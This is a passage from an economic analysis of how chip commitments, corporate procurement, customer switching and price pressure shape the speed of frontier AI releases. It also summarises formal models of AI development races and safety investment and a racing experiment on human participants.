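A fixed bill for chips makes it more expensive to delay a release. Suppose a developer has a finished model that would add $1 billion a month to its sales, and serving the extra customers would take $400 million a month in chip rent. If the developer rents chips only as it needs them, a month of extra safety testing loses it $1 billion in sales but saves $400 million in rent, so the delay costs $600 million. If it has already committed to the chips, it saves nothing, and the same delay costs the full $1 billion, which is two thirds more.

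This works only if the chips would otherwise stand idle. When customers are using every chip set aside for them, a new model has to replace an old one, and the developer gains only if customers will pay more for the same computing time. Demand for Anthropic's compute has historically exceeded its capacity, according to a passage in the prospectus cited in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). Anthropic therefore had little idle capacity for much of its growth.

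A developer can also put spare chips to other uses. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool", which the company divides between customers and its own work. If Anthropic holds a model back for a month, it can use the chips meant for that model's customers to train the next one. Those chips won't bring in any money that month, but Anthropic has enough cash to wait for a while, and it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year, according to Mowshowitz.

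Anthropic could still pay its suppliers after a single month without a new model. The pressure is more likely to come from a run of disappointing months, because its compute commitments are based on sales continuing to rise. That pressure should be weakest while customers are waiting for capacity, and strongest when they start leaving for a rival while Anthropic's bills keep growing.

Cloud providers are under similar pressure. Rijo reports that Alphabet has committed to $924.4 billion of purchases and has guaranteed another $98.5 billion that other firms owe for data centres and power equipment. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company spent $51.4 billion on equipment and buildings in the third quarter, more than the cash its operations brought in, which left it with negative free cash flow of $9.1 billion. Amazon's free cash flow was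 negative $42.4 billion over twelve months.

Cloud providers need someone to use this capacity, but it doesn't have to be any particular developer. In a single quarter, Amazon's Bedrock added models from OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and two Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. If Anthropic delayed a release, Amazon could still earn money from customers who chose another model. Providers therefore have a strong interest in the overall growth of AI use, but a much weaker one in any single release date.

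### When customers take chips from research

Corporate demand can also slow a developer down. A chip being used to summarise an insurer's medical reports cannot train a model at the same time, so when capacity is short, more customers mean less research. That would delay later models, but not a finished one unless the developer lacked the chips to serve it. Safety research could lose chips in the same way.

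Microsoft has turned away some cloud business in favor of its own AI research. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, explained the decision publicly in October 2025. "We have to fund our own R&D and model capability", he said, adding that he felt better the day after each refusal, according to CRN Asia. Microsoft has since announced more than a dozen models of its own.

Chips are not fully interchangeable. Google sells one version of its latest TPU for training and another for inference, the work of running a finished model for users. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it could end up with leased or dedicated infrastructure that doesn't suit its needs, as Gan notes. A developer with the wrong kind of chip can't move all of its spare capacity from serving customers to research, or back. This weakens the competition between the two uses, but it also makes the fixed bill harder to offset,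 because chips built for serving customers are less useful while a model awaits release.

The size of the effect depends on how much computing power customers use. Gan estimates from one frontier developer's 2026 accounts that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending went to things other than serving paying customers. If chips were divided in roughly the same proportions as spending, customers used at most 27 of every 100. If their use suddenly grew by a third, to 36 chips, and the developer could not get more capacity, the chips left for everything else would fall from 73 to 64, or about 12 per cent. Research would slow by less than that if, as Gan assumes, the last chips added to a project contribute less than the first. The developer could also protect research by rationing its customers or charging them more.

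Over a longer period, customers pay for more chips than they use. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter covered about 97 per cent of its operating expenses, including research. If Gan's figure is roughly right for Anthropic, losing all its customers would free about a quarter of its computing power but remove the income that pays for nearly all of it. Over any period longer than a temporary chip shortage, corporate demand almost certainly makes research faster.

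The evidence on release dates is thinner, but it also points to faster releases. A developer with a fixed compute bill has some reason to sell a finished model, and more reason when its growth slows, while competition for chips gives it little reason to hold the model back. Anthropic was in that position in the third quarter of 2026, when its growth slowed and it was reportedly considering an earlier release of its next model. The compute bill may have added to the pressure from lost business and the coming share sale, but the accounts don't show how much.

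## Procurement cycles and how quickly companies change models

Anthropic owes suppliers about $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, according to Sacra. That is $5.8 billion a month, slightly more than the company's average monthly revenue in the third quarter. The payments are part of about $895.4 billion in commitments, a total Anthropic first disclosed in its amended prospectus (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). They give Anthropic a reason to release a new model sooner only if customers would spend less, or spend elsewhere, while they waited for it.

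Premise 2 is that corporate income moves quickly to newer or better models. Companies do move quickly between versions from a developer they have already approved, but they take much longer to approve a new supplier. In the summer of 2026, they also shifted some of their use from the most capable models to cheaper ones.

### Why approval takes months

The hypothetical insurer took six months to get from a stopped trial to a signed contract. The security office first asked where policyholders' records would be stored, who at the developer could read them and how soon the developer would report a breach. The lawyers then negotiated zero data retention and a promise not to train models on the insurer's files, and settled who would pay if a wrong summary led to a wrong decision on a claim. Finance came last, after the claims team's test, because usage charges are hard to predict and nobody had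 put them in that year's budget. Before the two-year contract ends, the insurer will repeat a shorter version of this process to decide whether to renew.

Companies rarely publish how long each step takes, so the times below are hypothetical, chosen to fit the insurer's six months. They show which steps the insurer would have to repeat if it later changed models.

| Step | First approval of a developer | New version from the same developer | Rival's model through an approved cloud provider |
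|---|---|---|---|
| Security review | 6 weeks | None | 1 week |
| Legal terms | 8 weeks | None | 1 week |
| Test on 500 closed files | 4 weeks | 3 days | 1 week |
| Budget and signature | 8 weeks | None | None |
| Total | 26 weeks | 3 days | 3 weeks |

An insurer that buys AI models through a cloud provider needs no new contract to adopt a new version from the same developer, and it can reuse its test files. An engineer changes the model's name in the insurer's software in minutes, and the claims team spends three days comparing the two versions' summaries. Switching to a rival's model takes longer because the model may respond differently to the same instructions and come with its own terms of use. But if the same cloud provider offers that model, the insurer doesn't have to set up payment or check data storage again.

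This shortcut is one reason developers sell through cloud providers. Sacra notes that companies can buy Claude this way through procurement relationships they already have. In the January 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues, 65 per cent of large companies preferred products from their existing suppliers when available, citing trust, integration with their existing systems and simpler procurement. Slow approval therefore protects established suppliers from newcomers, but does little to protect them from each other once a customer has approved several.

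AI purchases also seem to meet less resistance than purchases of other software. Menlo Ventures (2025) found in a late 2025 survey that 47 per cent of AI deals led to a product in regular use, against 25 per cent for ordinary software. These success rates don't measure how long approval took, but buyers keen enough to finish the process may also speed it up.

Customers may be unable to use a new model straight away even if they have already approved its developer. Mowshowitz lists data retention among the problems with Anthropic's Fable models. A Financial Times article, *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*, mentions data retention rules that the Trump administration imposed. If a new model requires prompts to be stored, a customer like the insurer, whose contract promises zero data retention, has to consult its lawyers again. The three-day change then takes weeks, or the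 insurer stays with the older model.

### How quickly customers take up new versions

Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed 150 technical decision-makers at large companies and start-ups in the summer of 2025 for its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*. Over the previous year, 66 per cent had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier, 23 per cent had not changed models and 11 per cent had changed supplier. Within a month of the release of Anthropic's Claude 4 models, 45 per cent of Anthropic users in the survey had moved to Claude 4 Sonnet. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, but the finding that few companies change supplier does not particularly favour Anthropic, which was then trying to win customers from OpenAI.

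Wang and colleagues found that three quarters of Anthropic's customers regularly used its newest models, Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, while only 46 per cent of OpenAI's customers were using a version of GPT-5.2. The researchers explain that many companies adopted OpenAI's earlier models first and found that they still "work well enough". The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, because Sonnet 4.5 had been on sale since September 2025 and GPT-5.2 only since December.

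According to Anthropic's prospectus, model versions released in the six months to 30 September 2026 brought in more than 80 per cent of the company's third-quarter revenue. Spending by a customer who chose a model in March and kept it through the summer would be in the other part, which was less than 20 per cent.

Card and billing data from Ramp, listed by Willison (2026), allow a rough check. They link 63 per cent of companies' July spending on Anthropic to a named model. Recent models, counted here as Opus 4.7 and later, accounted for 71 per cent of that linked spending, and the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 for most of the rest. Opus 5 was on sale for only the last eight days of July, the first month of the quarter, so a figure above 80 per cent for the whole quarter is believable.

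The 80 per cent figure is a less clear measure of what customers want. In a chat window or coding tool, the developer usually chooses which model appears first, and many users never change it. Developers also retire old models, and one that replaced its whole range every six months would earn all its revenue from recent versions even if no customer cared about having the latest. The figure is strong evidence that companies accept new versions quickly, but showing that they would have left without those versions requires evidence about movement between developers.

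### Staying with a supplier while using others

Anthropic's net revenue retention of about 900 per cent could hide the loss of many customers. The measure adds up spending by all of the previous year's customers, so growth among those who stay can outweigh the loss of those who leave. For example, if ten customers each spent $100,000 last year, and this year four left and the other six spent $1.5 million each, total spending would rise from $1 million to $9 million. Retention would be 900 per cent, although 40 per cent of the customers had left.

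The measure also covers a year of extraordinary growth. If revenue grew for four quarters at the third quarter's slower pace of 47 per cent, it would multiply by about 4.7, and retention would fall to roughly half its present level even if no customers left. A company that moved from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 and then to Opus 5 counts as retained throughout. High retention therefore shows loyalty to a supplier, which may depend on a steady flow of new models.

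Analysts disagree about how firmly customers are tied to their AI suppliers. PitchBook argued in June that a lead on test scores loses half its value in six to twelve months, while switching costs last. It pointed to companies that have built Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, into their systems for testing and releasing software. But its analyst Harrison Rolfes said in an interview in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* that Anthropic still needed to become so deeply integrated into its customers' work that switching would be almost impossible.

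Wang and colleagues found that 81 per cent of large companies were using at least three families of models, up from 68 per cent less than a year earlier. This includes models that a company was only testing, so some of these companies may have relied on one supplier for nearly all their work. Even so, a company that is testing a second developer's model has usually begun the slowest part of procurement, and can move work to that model much sooner than a company that has not started.

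A company with two approved suppliers can change developers without ending a contract, by sending fewer requests to one and more to the other. Sacra reports that companies often shift work between OpenAI and Anthropic as new releases change which model is best at a task, and that the next release can bring the work back. Menlo's question about changing supplier might not count such a customer, so the 11 per cent it found in 2025 is probably too low a measure of how much money can move between developers.

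Contracts commit customers to little of that spending. Anthropic's backlog is worth less than one quarter's revenue, and customers who pay by usage can spend less without waiting for a renewal date.

A new model's rapid growth can exaggerate how much spending moves between developers. Some of the spending on GPT-6 Astra in its first two weeks, for example, must have come from customers replacing OpenAI's older models. Companies also shift spending between developers for reasons unrelated to a new model. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to a Forbes report cited by Sacra.

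### What a month's delay might cost Anthropic

We can use the 80 per cent figure to start estimating how much a developer loses by waiting. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, and customers spent 80 per cent of that on recent versions, which is $13.6 billion, or about $4.5 billion a month. A month without those versions would have cost Anthropic the full $4.5 billion only if none of these customers had used an older model instead.

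Most of the spending would probably have continued without the newer versions, because the insurer's handlers still have claims to process and last spring's model still summarises medical reports. The loss is the spending that depends on the newer versions, such as spending on work that older models do too badly to be worth paying for, or on work that would otherwise go to a rival. Nobody outside Anthropic can observe this share, so the percentages below are assumptions. The figures in the last column are for a case where six versions bring in equal revenue and only one of them is late.

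| Assumed share that customers would not have spent on older models | Loss if all recent versions are missing for a month | Loss if one of six equal versions is a month late |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.45 billion | $75 million |
| 30% | $1.35 billion | $225 million |
| 60% | $2.7 billion | $450 million |

A decision about a release date normally concerns one model, so the last column is closer to the decision managers face. For a month of extra testing, $75 million is a lot, but it is about 1.3 per cent of Anthropic's monthly revenue, while $450 million is about 8 per cent. The assumed share matters more than any other number here. It should be low when a new version is a small improvement and rivals have nothing better, and high when a rival has just released a model that customers prefer.

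The table omits factors that push in both directions. Some spending is only postponed, because a customer who waits a month for a better coding model may still have the same program to write. But a customer who leaves may stay away for much longer than a month, which loses more revenue when existing customers are multiplying their spending. If a company paying $100,000 a year increased its spending in line with Anthropic's average, a year later it would be paying $900,000. Losing that customer because of a delay would mean losing the growth too.

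The Financial Times article reports that Anthropic's revenue growth suffered in June 2026 and then rebounded, and that the slowdown was largely due to the US government's decision to limit the rollout of Fable. Second-quarter revenue still more than doubled. Holding back a top model therefore hurt growth only briefly, and older models continued to sell. The episode is an imperfect guide to a voluntary delay, since customers knew that the government was responsible and might have been less patient with a developer that chose to wait.

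The slower growth of the third quarter is harder to interpret. Mowshowitz attributes it to Anthropic's models being weaker in practice than its rivals' at the time. He cites users' dislike of Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, the strength of GPT-6 Astra, and Fable's data retention terms. He also notes claims that AI use dips in those months. If he is right about quality, growth slowed because Anthropic's models were disappointing rather than late. A developer in that position might do better to spend another month improving a model than to release it early.

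### Why companies say they switch

In 2024, Menlo asked organisations why they moved to a new model. The most common reason was security and safety (46 per cent), followed by price (44 per cent), performance (42 per cent) and expanded capabilities (41 per cent), according to a passage quoted by Willison (2024). By mid-2025, performance had moved to first place. It was the main argument for changing supplier for 61 per cent, while price mattered to 36 per cent and security and compliance to 22 per cent, according to *Changing of the guard*, a German news report by heise on the later survey.

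Companies' interest in safety probably fell by less than the survey results suggest, which is a drop of half within a year. The four answers in 2024 were within five percentage points of one another, so none clearly led. "Performance" and "expanded capabilities" also overlap, and listing them separately may have reduced support for each. The respondents to the later survey were technical leaders who build products with AI, and their priorities may differ from those of other staff. An insurer's engineers, for example, would probably put accurate summaries ahead of data protection, which its security office would put first.

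The procurement cycle may also explain why companies rarely give security as a reason for switching. A supplier that fails the security review never gets a contract, so the customer has no reason to leave it later. Once several suppliers have passed, the customer chooses between them on performance and price. This would be more likely in 2025 than in 2024, because more companies had finished their reviews. Wang and colleagues found that about 80 per cent of large companies were comfortable with models hosted directly by developers, up from about 40 per cent in March 2024.

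Both versions of the security answer also cover risks to the buyer, such as leaked records or regulatory fines, so the 46 per cent is weak evidence that corporate buyers make developers more careful about misuse.

### Customers who would rather not change

A new model version can be better on average but worse at one customer's task. Suppose an insurer's instructions stop its current model from confusing two drugs with similar names. The next version follows those instructions slightly differently, and the error returns in one file out of fifty. Nobody at the insurer will know until someone checks, which is why many corporate customers want to stay on a fixed version and choose when to move.

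If a handler can compare ten summaries an hour, checking 500 files takes 50 hours and costs $3,000 at $60 an hour. A developer that released a version every six weeks would give the insurer about nine tests a year, costing $27,000, or roughly a tenth of its annual bill of $252,000. A bank with fifty different uses of AI would have to run fifty sets of tests. Such a customer may do best to test every third version and skip the others, in which case a month's delay to a skipped version would not change what it spends.

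Companies with slow approval processes care more about when an old model is retired than about when a new one is released. Developers have a reason to retire old models because each one takes up chips and staff time. If a developer gives 60 days' notice and an insurer needs 90 days to test and approve a replacement, the insurer has to start looking for one before it gets notice. It may then ask for a longer notice period in its next contract. If the developer agrees, it has to support more old models at once, which makes frequent releases more expensive.

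Some customers are slow to change models. Even among Menlo's respondents, who were technical people at companies building AI products, 23 per cent had kept the same model for a year. Many of OpenAI's customers also use older models. Such customers appear to account for a modest part of Anthropic's revenue, given how much came from recent versions. But forced upgrades would produce the same figure, since customers who change reluctantly when an old model is about to be withdrawn also bring in revenue from a recent version.

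### The pull of cheaper models

Menlo concluded in 2025 that companies switch models for better performance rather than lower prices. Even when older models became ten times cheaper, its respondents moved to the best model available. Open models, which anyone can download and run, were then nine to twelve months behind the leading closed ones, and their share of companies' AI work had fallen from 19 to 13 per cent.

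A year later, buyers had become more sensitive to price. Developers bill by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. The average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell 41 per cent from its March 2026 peak, from $1.15 to 68 cents, according to Ramp data reported by Fortune (2026). Frontier models' share of use fell from about 53 per cent in early August to 45 per cent in September. In August the top 1 per cent of spenders, who supply about 80 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's corporate revenue, cut their spending per employee by nearly 10 per cent.

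Much of the change was in the quality of the alternatives. *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* (Tunguz, 2026) compared models on an index of test results. The best open model averaged 47.5 per cent of the leading model's score in the thirteen weeks from November 2025, and 70.9 per cent in the thirteen weeks to the end of May 2026. The security objection to some of these models has weakened too. Menlo found companies reluctant to use services run by Chinese developers, but Sacra reports that American firms now offer Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, on computers in the United States with zero data retention.

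Tunguz also found that 84 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models, went to models well short of the best. In one week of August, the six models that handled most of the traffic cost about 50 cents per million tokens, compared with $20 for Fable 5. He expects each new top model to win less business than the one before.

A model's share of tokens can be very different from its share of spending, however. If 84 per cent of tokens cost 50 cents per million and the other 16 per cent cost $20, the expensive models account for 88 per cent of spending. Even at $5 per million, they would account for about two thirds. OpenRouter's figures also leave out customers who buy directly from developers, as Tunguz acknowledges, and those customers probably use the best models more.

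A low price per token can also mislead buyers, because a cheap model loses its advantage if it needs many attempts. At $1 an attempt, a model that succeeds one time in four costs $4 per finished task on average, not including the cost of paying someone to find the failed attempts. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (Rolfes, 2026) estimates that Opus 4.8, despite its high price per token, finishes a typical corporate task for about $2.56 at a fixed standard of quality, and judges it the best model for the money.

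Sales of Fable 5 show that price limits corporate demand even for the most powerful model. A month after its launch, it accounted for 6 per cent of the tokens companies bought from Anthropic and 11 per cent of the spending, according to Ramp data cited by Tunguz. Kharazian writes in *Cracks in the AI Thesis* that the companies sampled were more technically minded than Ramp's usual customers, so Fable's real share was probably lower. The cheaper Opus 5 overtook it in business spending within about a month of going on sale.

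*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that AI spending by Ramp's customers recovered from the drop to reach a new peak in October, and that the top 1 per cent of spenders also spent more. But total spending grew by only 1.65 per cent that month, a pace of about 22 per cent a year. A developer used to doubling its revenue would need to win business from rivals to keep doing so.

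Cheaper models can win business. The Financial Times article reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose by 35 per cent in under two months after a slow start to the year, helped by the July launch of GPT-5.6, which costs much less than Fable 5. Price cuts often arrive with new versions. Nolan notes that lower prices reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by $600 million, partly through cuts introduced with new models. Price pressure therefore still gives a developer a reason to release quickly, but this applies mainly to its cheaper models and much less to its most powerful one, which usually has the greatest need for extra safety testing.

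## Economic models of customers, speed and safety

Economists use formal models to study what a developer would have done with different customers, which accounts and surveys of customer spending can't show. They assume what each firm wants and work out what it would do. Models of races usually predict less safety, and in them customers are at most part of the winner's prize. In models of supply chains, customers bear the losses from an AI model's mistakes, so they are usually predicted to pay for fewer mistakes.

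*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, wins (*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, 2021). If a disaster follows, every team gets nothing.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8 and team B has 0.7. If A chooses a safety level of 0.5, its score is 0.3, and B can win the prize with any safety level below 0.4. A can respond by cutting its own safety, and then B can cut again, even though neither team wants a disaster. If B cuts its safety to zero, A stays ahead only with a safety level below 0.1.

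According to *Racing to the Precipice*, extra teams, greater enmity between teams, and information about the other teams can all increase the danger. Information can do so because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much safety it would have to give up to win.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner gains a large advantage and a disaster hits everyone. It finds that the players deploy early, as if there were no risk, however large the catastrophe. If a rival is going to deploy anyway, a developer that holds back loses the advantage and is still exposed to the disaster. This result is the opposite of standard investment theory, in which waiting is more valuable the more harm a mistake would do, which suggests that a large enough disaster would make everyone wait.

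The prize in these economic models could be profit, prestige or military power. The economic models support premise 3, that developers release AI models sooner than they otherwise would, only if corporate customers make up much of the prize.

### Gan's race between three developers

Gan (2026) numerically models a race between three developers in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Each developer divides its computing power among customers (i), capability research (x) and safety research (s), so that i + x + s = 1. In the main version, safety research stays at 5 per cent and each developer chooses its share for capability research. The race covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Computing power doubles every six months.

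Each developer tries to maximise its payoff, U:

U = e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

H is the total danger from all three developers' work, and e^(−H) is the chance of getting through the period without a catastrophe. A catastrophe at any developer wipes out the value of all three. T is the month in which the developer finishes, and r is the discount rate on later income, 0.25 per cent a month. Π is a commercial prize that only one developer wins, p is this developer's chance of winning it, and B is what the developer is worth without it. A year's head start over two level rivals raises p from 33 to 55 per cent.

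The developers go faster than they would if they acted together, partly because they are competing for the prize. There is also an externality, because a developer that speeds up considers the danger to its own business but ignores the danger to its rivals. At this pace, if all three delayed by a month, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 73 per cent. No developer will slow down on its own, because it would lose too much of its chance at the prize.

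The table shows the effect of removing one or both forces. Gan reports all the figures except the 37 months, which follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| Situation | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They compete for the prize but count all the danger their own research adds | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
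| They ignore the danger to rivals, but speed no longer helps to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets one research share for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The contest and the externality multiply each other's effects, so the share of the gap that each explains depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap to the common rule's 6 per cent. Removing the externality first lowers it to 33 per cent, which leaves 39 per cent of the gap to the contest. The average of the contest's two shares is 65 per cent.

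The common rule gives research 0.06 per cent of computing power, which is close to a halt and which no government or industry seems likely to accept. Gan also calculates the best rule that delays the end of takeoff by at most 12 months. Under that rule, research gets 7.7 per cent of computing power and the probability of catastrophe is 47 per cent.

### How much depends on the calibration

The 18 months and the 75 per cent are inputs to the model. Gan took them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing developers would put half their computing power into research. Gan then chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such fast research, given the other assumptions, but it can't show that the contest is that strong.

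If a head start mattered half as much, developers would put 8 per cent into research, takeoff would last 29 months and the probability of catastrophe would be 49 per cent. If it mattered twice as much, they would put 95 per cent into research, the most the model allows, and takeoff would last under 15 months.

The contest's share of the gap also depends on the assumed probability of catastrophe. When Gan assumes 25 per cent instead of 75 per cent, the contest explains 69 per cent of the gap if removed first and 20 per cent if removed second, or 44 per cent on average. Below about 12 per cent, discounting and the externality would push research beyond half of computing power even without the contest. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent. Those estimates don't assume a takeoff at full speed, so they should be lower than the figure the model needs.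 Even so, someone who thinks a fast takeoff is fairly safe has little reason to accept Gan's estimate of the contest's importance.

Customers barely appear in the model. They get whatever computing power is left over, 45 per cent in the main version, but what they pay doesn't enter U. A developer that diverts chips from customers therefore loses no income, and the growth of computing power doesn't depend on sales. The commercial prize may include future corporate business, but the model has no separate figure for it. The model covers how fast developers improve their AI, but not how long they wait before selling a finished model.

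Gan does mention that customers could matter if they can easily switch to a later model, because arriving first would then help a developer without deciding who leads in the end. That complicates premise 2, that corporate income moves quickly to better models. Easy switching gives a developer that has fallen behind a reason to release its next model quickly, but it also shortens every lead, which reduces the value of arriving first.

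### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. An outside auditor and an independent board committee provide further oversight. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on speed.

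Gan therefore expects it not to slow the race, because each developer would still gain as much from going faster. A voluntary promise to slow down would not hold either. If one developer cut its research to the level set by the common rule, its rivals would still put 35 per cent of their computing power into research. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 57 per cent, a reduction only 27 per cent as large as the one the common rule achieves.

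The accord could still lead developers to do more safety work. When Gan raises every developer's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, the developers respond by raising their research share from 50 to 75 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 per cent. It would fall further without that response.

But 25 and 75 add up to 100, so these developers no longer serve any customers. This is possible only because the model leaves out what customers pay. Anthropic depends on corporate income and could not do this for long. The model therefore probably overstates how far developers would offset extra safety work with faster research. In this respect, dependence on corporate customers would protect safety, because a developer has to use some of its chips to serve them.

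### Should customers or research give up computing power?

In a companion paper, Gan asks where extra computing power for safety should come from. A regulator wants to reduce the probability of catastrophe while limiting how much service customers lose and how long progress is delayed. It can take chips from customers, which reduces service immediately, or from capability research, which delays better models. Either way, the same amount of safety work gets done. Slower research also gives that work more time to produce results before more dangerous models arrive, although the world then spends longer with each model.

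Whether only customers should give up chips during takeoff, or research should too, depends on how many of the research chips customers can use when takeoff ends. If they can use them all, their share of computing power jumps from 45 to 95 per cent. Any delay then hurts them a lot, so it is better to take chips from customers during takeoff. If they can't use the freed chips, delay hurts them little, and research should give up some chips as well. The dividing line is a customer share of 63.5 per cent after takeoff.

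If customers' share of chips falls from 45 to 35 per cent and safety's rises from 5 to 15 per cent, with other uses unchanged, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 per cent. Doing more of the safety work early lowers it to 51 per cent, because early results provide protection from then on.

Losing a few chips delays research less when research already uses most of them. Once research has more than 64 per cent of the chips, taking some from research causes less delay than taking them from customers, however much compute customers can use. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending went on something other than serving paying customers, which suggests that the chips should come from research. But that figure includes free users and Anthropic's own use of its models, so research's share could be below 64 per cent.

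The result also depends on how the model values service to customers. If losing each chip hurts customers badly, the harm from taking more soon becomes large. Strong corporate demand would then be a reason to slow research rather than ration customers. In the model, a regulator makes this choice and the developer has no interests of its own. A real developer would also lose customers' payments if it took chips from them, and might lose its lead if it took chips from research.

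### Buyers who pay for mistakes

Customers have a much larger part in a model by Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. One developer sells access to several companies that compete with each other, such as a group of insurers. The model has four stages:

1. The developer decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each company bargains with the developer over the price of access.
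3. Each company decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The companies compete for their own customers by choosing how much to produce.

Each firm looks ahead, so the developer chooses its safety training knowing how it will affect the price it can charge. A company's cost for each unit it produces is

c = a + b/n^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b measures how expensive the remaining mistakes are, n is the amount of safety training data, and β measures how quickly more data reduces mistakes. The total n includes the developer's data and the company's own, but the developer's examples count for less because they fit the company's work less closely.

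Let a = 0.4, b = 0.2 and β = 0.5. With n = 100, the cost is 0.4 + 0.2/10 = 0.42. With n = 400, it is 0.4 + 0.2/20 = 0.41. Quadrupling the data halves the cost of mistakes, from 0.02 to 0.01. Halving it again would take 1,600 examples.

Suppose these costs are in dollars per claim and the hypothetical insurer handles a million claims. Going from 100 to 400 examples saves it $10,000. If each example costs $20 to prepare, the extra 300 cost $6,000, so adding them is worthwhile. Adding another 1,200 would cost $24,000 and save only $5,000. The insurer does best with about 292 examples. If it handled two million claims, it would do best with about 464, because preventing each type of mistake would save money on twice as many claims. More demand therefore leads to more safety training in this example, and Tsoy finds the same for the market as a whole.

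### Too much safety for the buyers, too little from the developer

Competing companies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. An insurer with fewer mistakes has lower costs, so it can win business from other insurers. The winner counts that business as a gain, but for the industry much of it is a transfer between insurers.

With five insurers selling very similar policies (0.8 on Tsoy's scale, where 1 means identical) and β = 0.5, the formulas give about 2.4 times as much safety training as would maximise the industry's profit. That is too much for the insurers' owners, but probably not for policyholders, whose claims go wrong less often. Tsoy's measure of industry profit leaves out the harm that mistakes do to policyholders.

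The developer's safety training helps every buyer, but the developer gets back only part of the benefit through higher prices. Suppose better training would cost the developer $3 million and save five insurers $1 million each, for a net gain of $2 million. If bargaining lets the developer collect half of each insurer's saving, it receives $2.5 million and loses $500,000, so it doesn't do the training. The insurers would be better off if they jointly paid more, but they negotiate separately and each would like the others to pay.

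Tsoy says only that the developer may invest too little in safety, because competition between buyers also makes them willing to pay more for a safer model. In Tsoy's economic model, the developer invests more when it charges a flat fee on top of the cost of usage than when it makes its profit on each token. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from usage charges, so its pricing may encourage less investment in safety than a flat fee would.

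All of this concerns everyday errors, such as toxic language or a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks because the cost formula depends on mistakes becoming steadily rarer as training data grows. Nobody can estimate the chance of losing control of an AI system by counting past cases, as they can with everyday errors. The analysis also applies only when the buyer bears the cost of the mistake, so it excludes most misuse by strangers.

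The main version of the model also has no rival developer or release date. It can explain why buyers would pay for a safer product, but it can't show whether they would wait for one.

### Rules that apply only to the buyer

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) argue in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that weak regulation can make an AI product less safe. In the simplest version of their model, a developer makes a general-purpose AI model and one other company adapts it for a particular use. The developer chooses a level of safety, and the company can then add to it. They share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product. Each pays for its own safety improvement, at a cost equal to the square of that improvement.

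If the developer and the company split the revenue equally and each unit of safety brings in 1 unit of revenue, each adds 0.25 units of safety, for a total of 0.5. If a regulator then requires the company, but not the developer, to bring the product's safety to at least 0.49, the developer can stop investing, because the company will provide all the safety itself rather than give up the product. Safety falls to 0.49. The developer's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.245, while the company's drops almost to zero. A weaker minimum of 0.38 reduces safety further, to 0.38, because the developer still stops investing.

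Rules for both firms can avoid this. If the developer has to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product has to reach 1, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.25. Without a regulator, both firms would still want this arrangement, but the company would do less than it promised once the developer had paid for its part. Regulation makes the promise credible, which might explain why some firms ask to be regulated.

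In Tsoy's model, weak rules do not backfire. A minimum below what companies would choose anyway changes nothing, and a higher one never reduces the developer's investment. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to the simple costs they assume and to their not modelling competition between buyers. The risk that weak rules backfire therefore depends on how a particular market works, and is greatest where the developer can count on a regulated buyer to make up for whatever the developer leaves out.

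### An experiment with racing companies

Formal models assume that firms calculate correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested what people do in a simple race. Of the 471 participants recruited online, 340 completed the experiment. Each played the role of a company competing with one other participant to develop a technology.

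In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 rather than 1 against a Safe rival and 2 rather than 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone further won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

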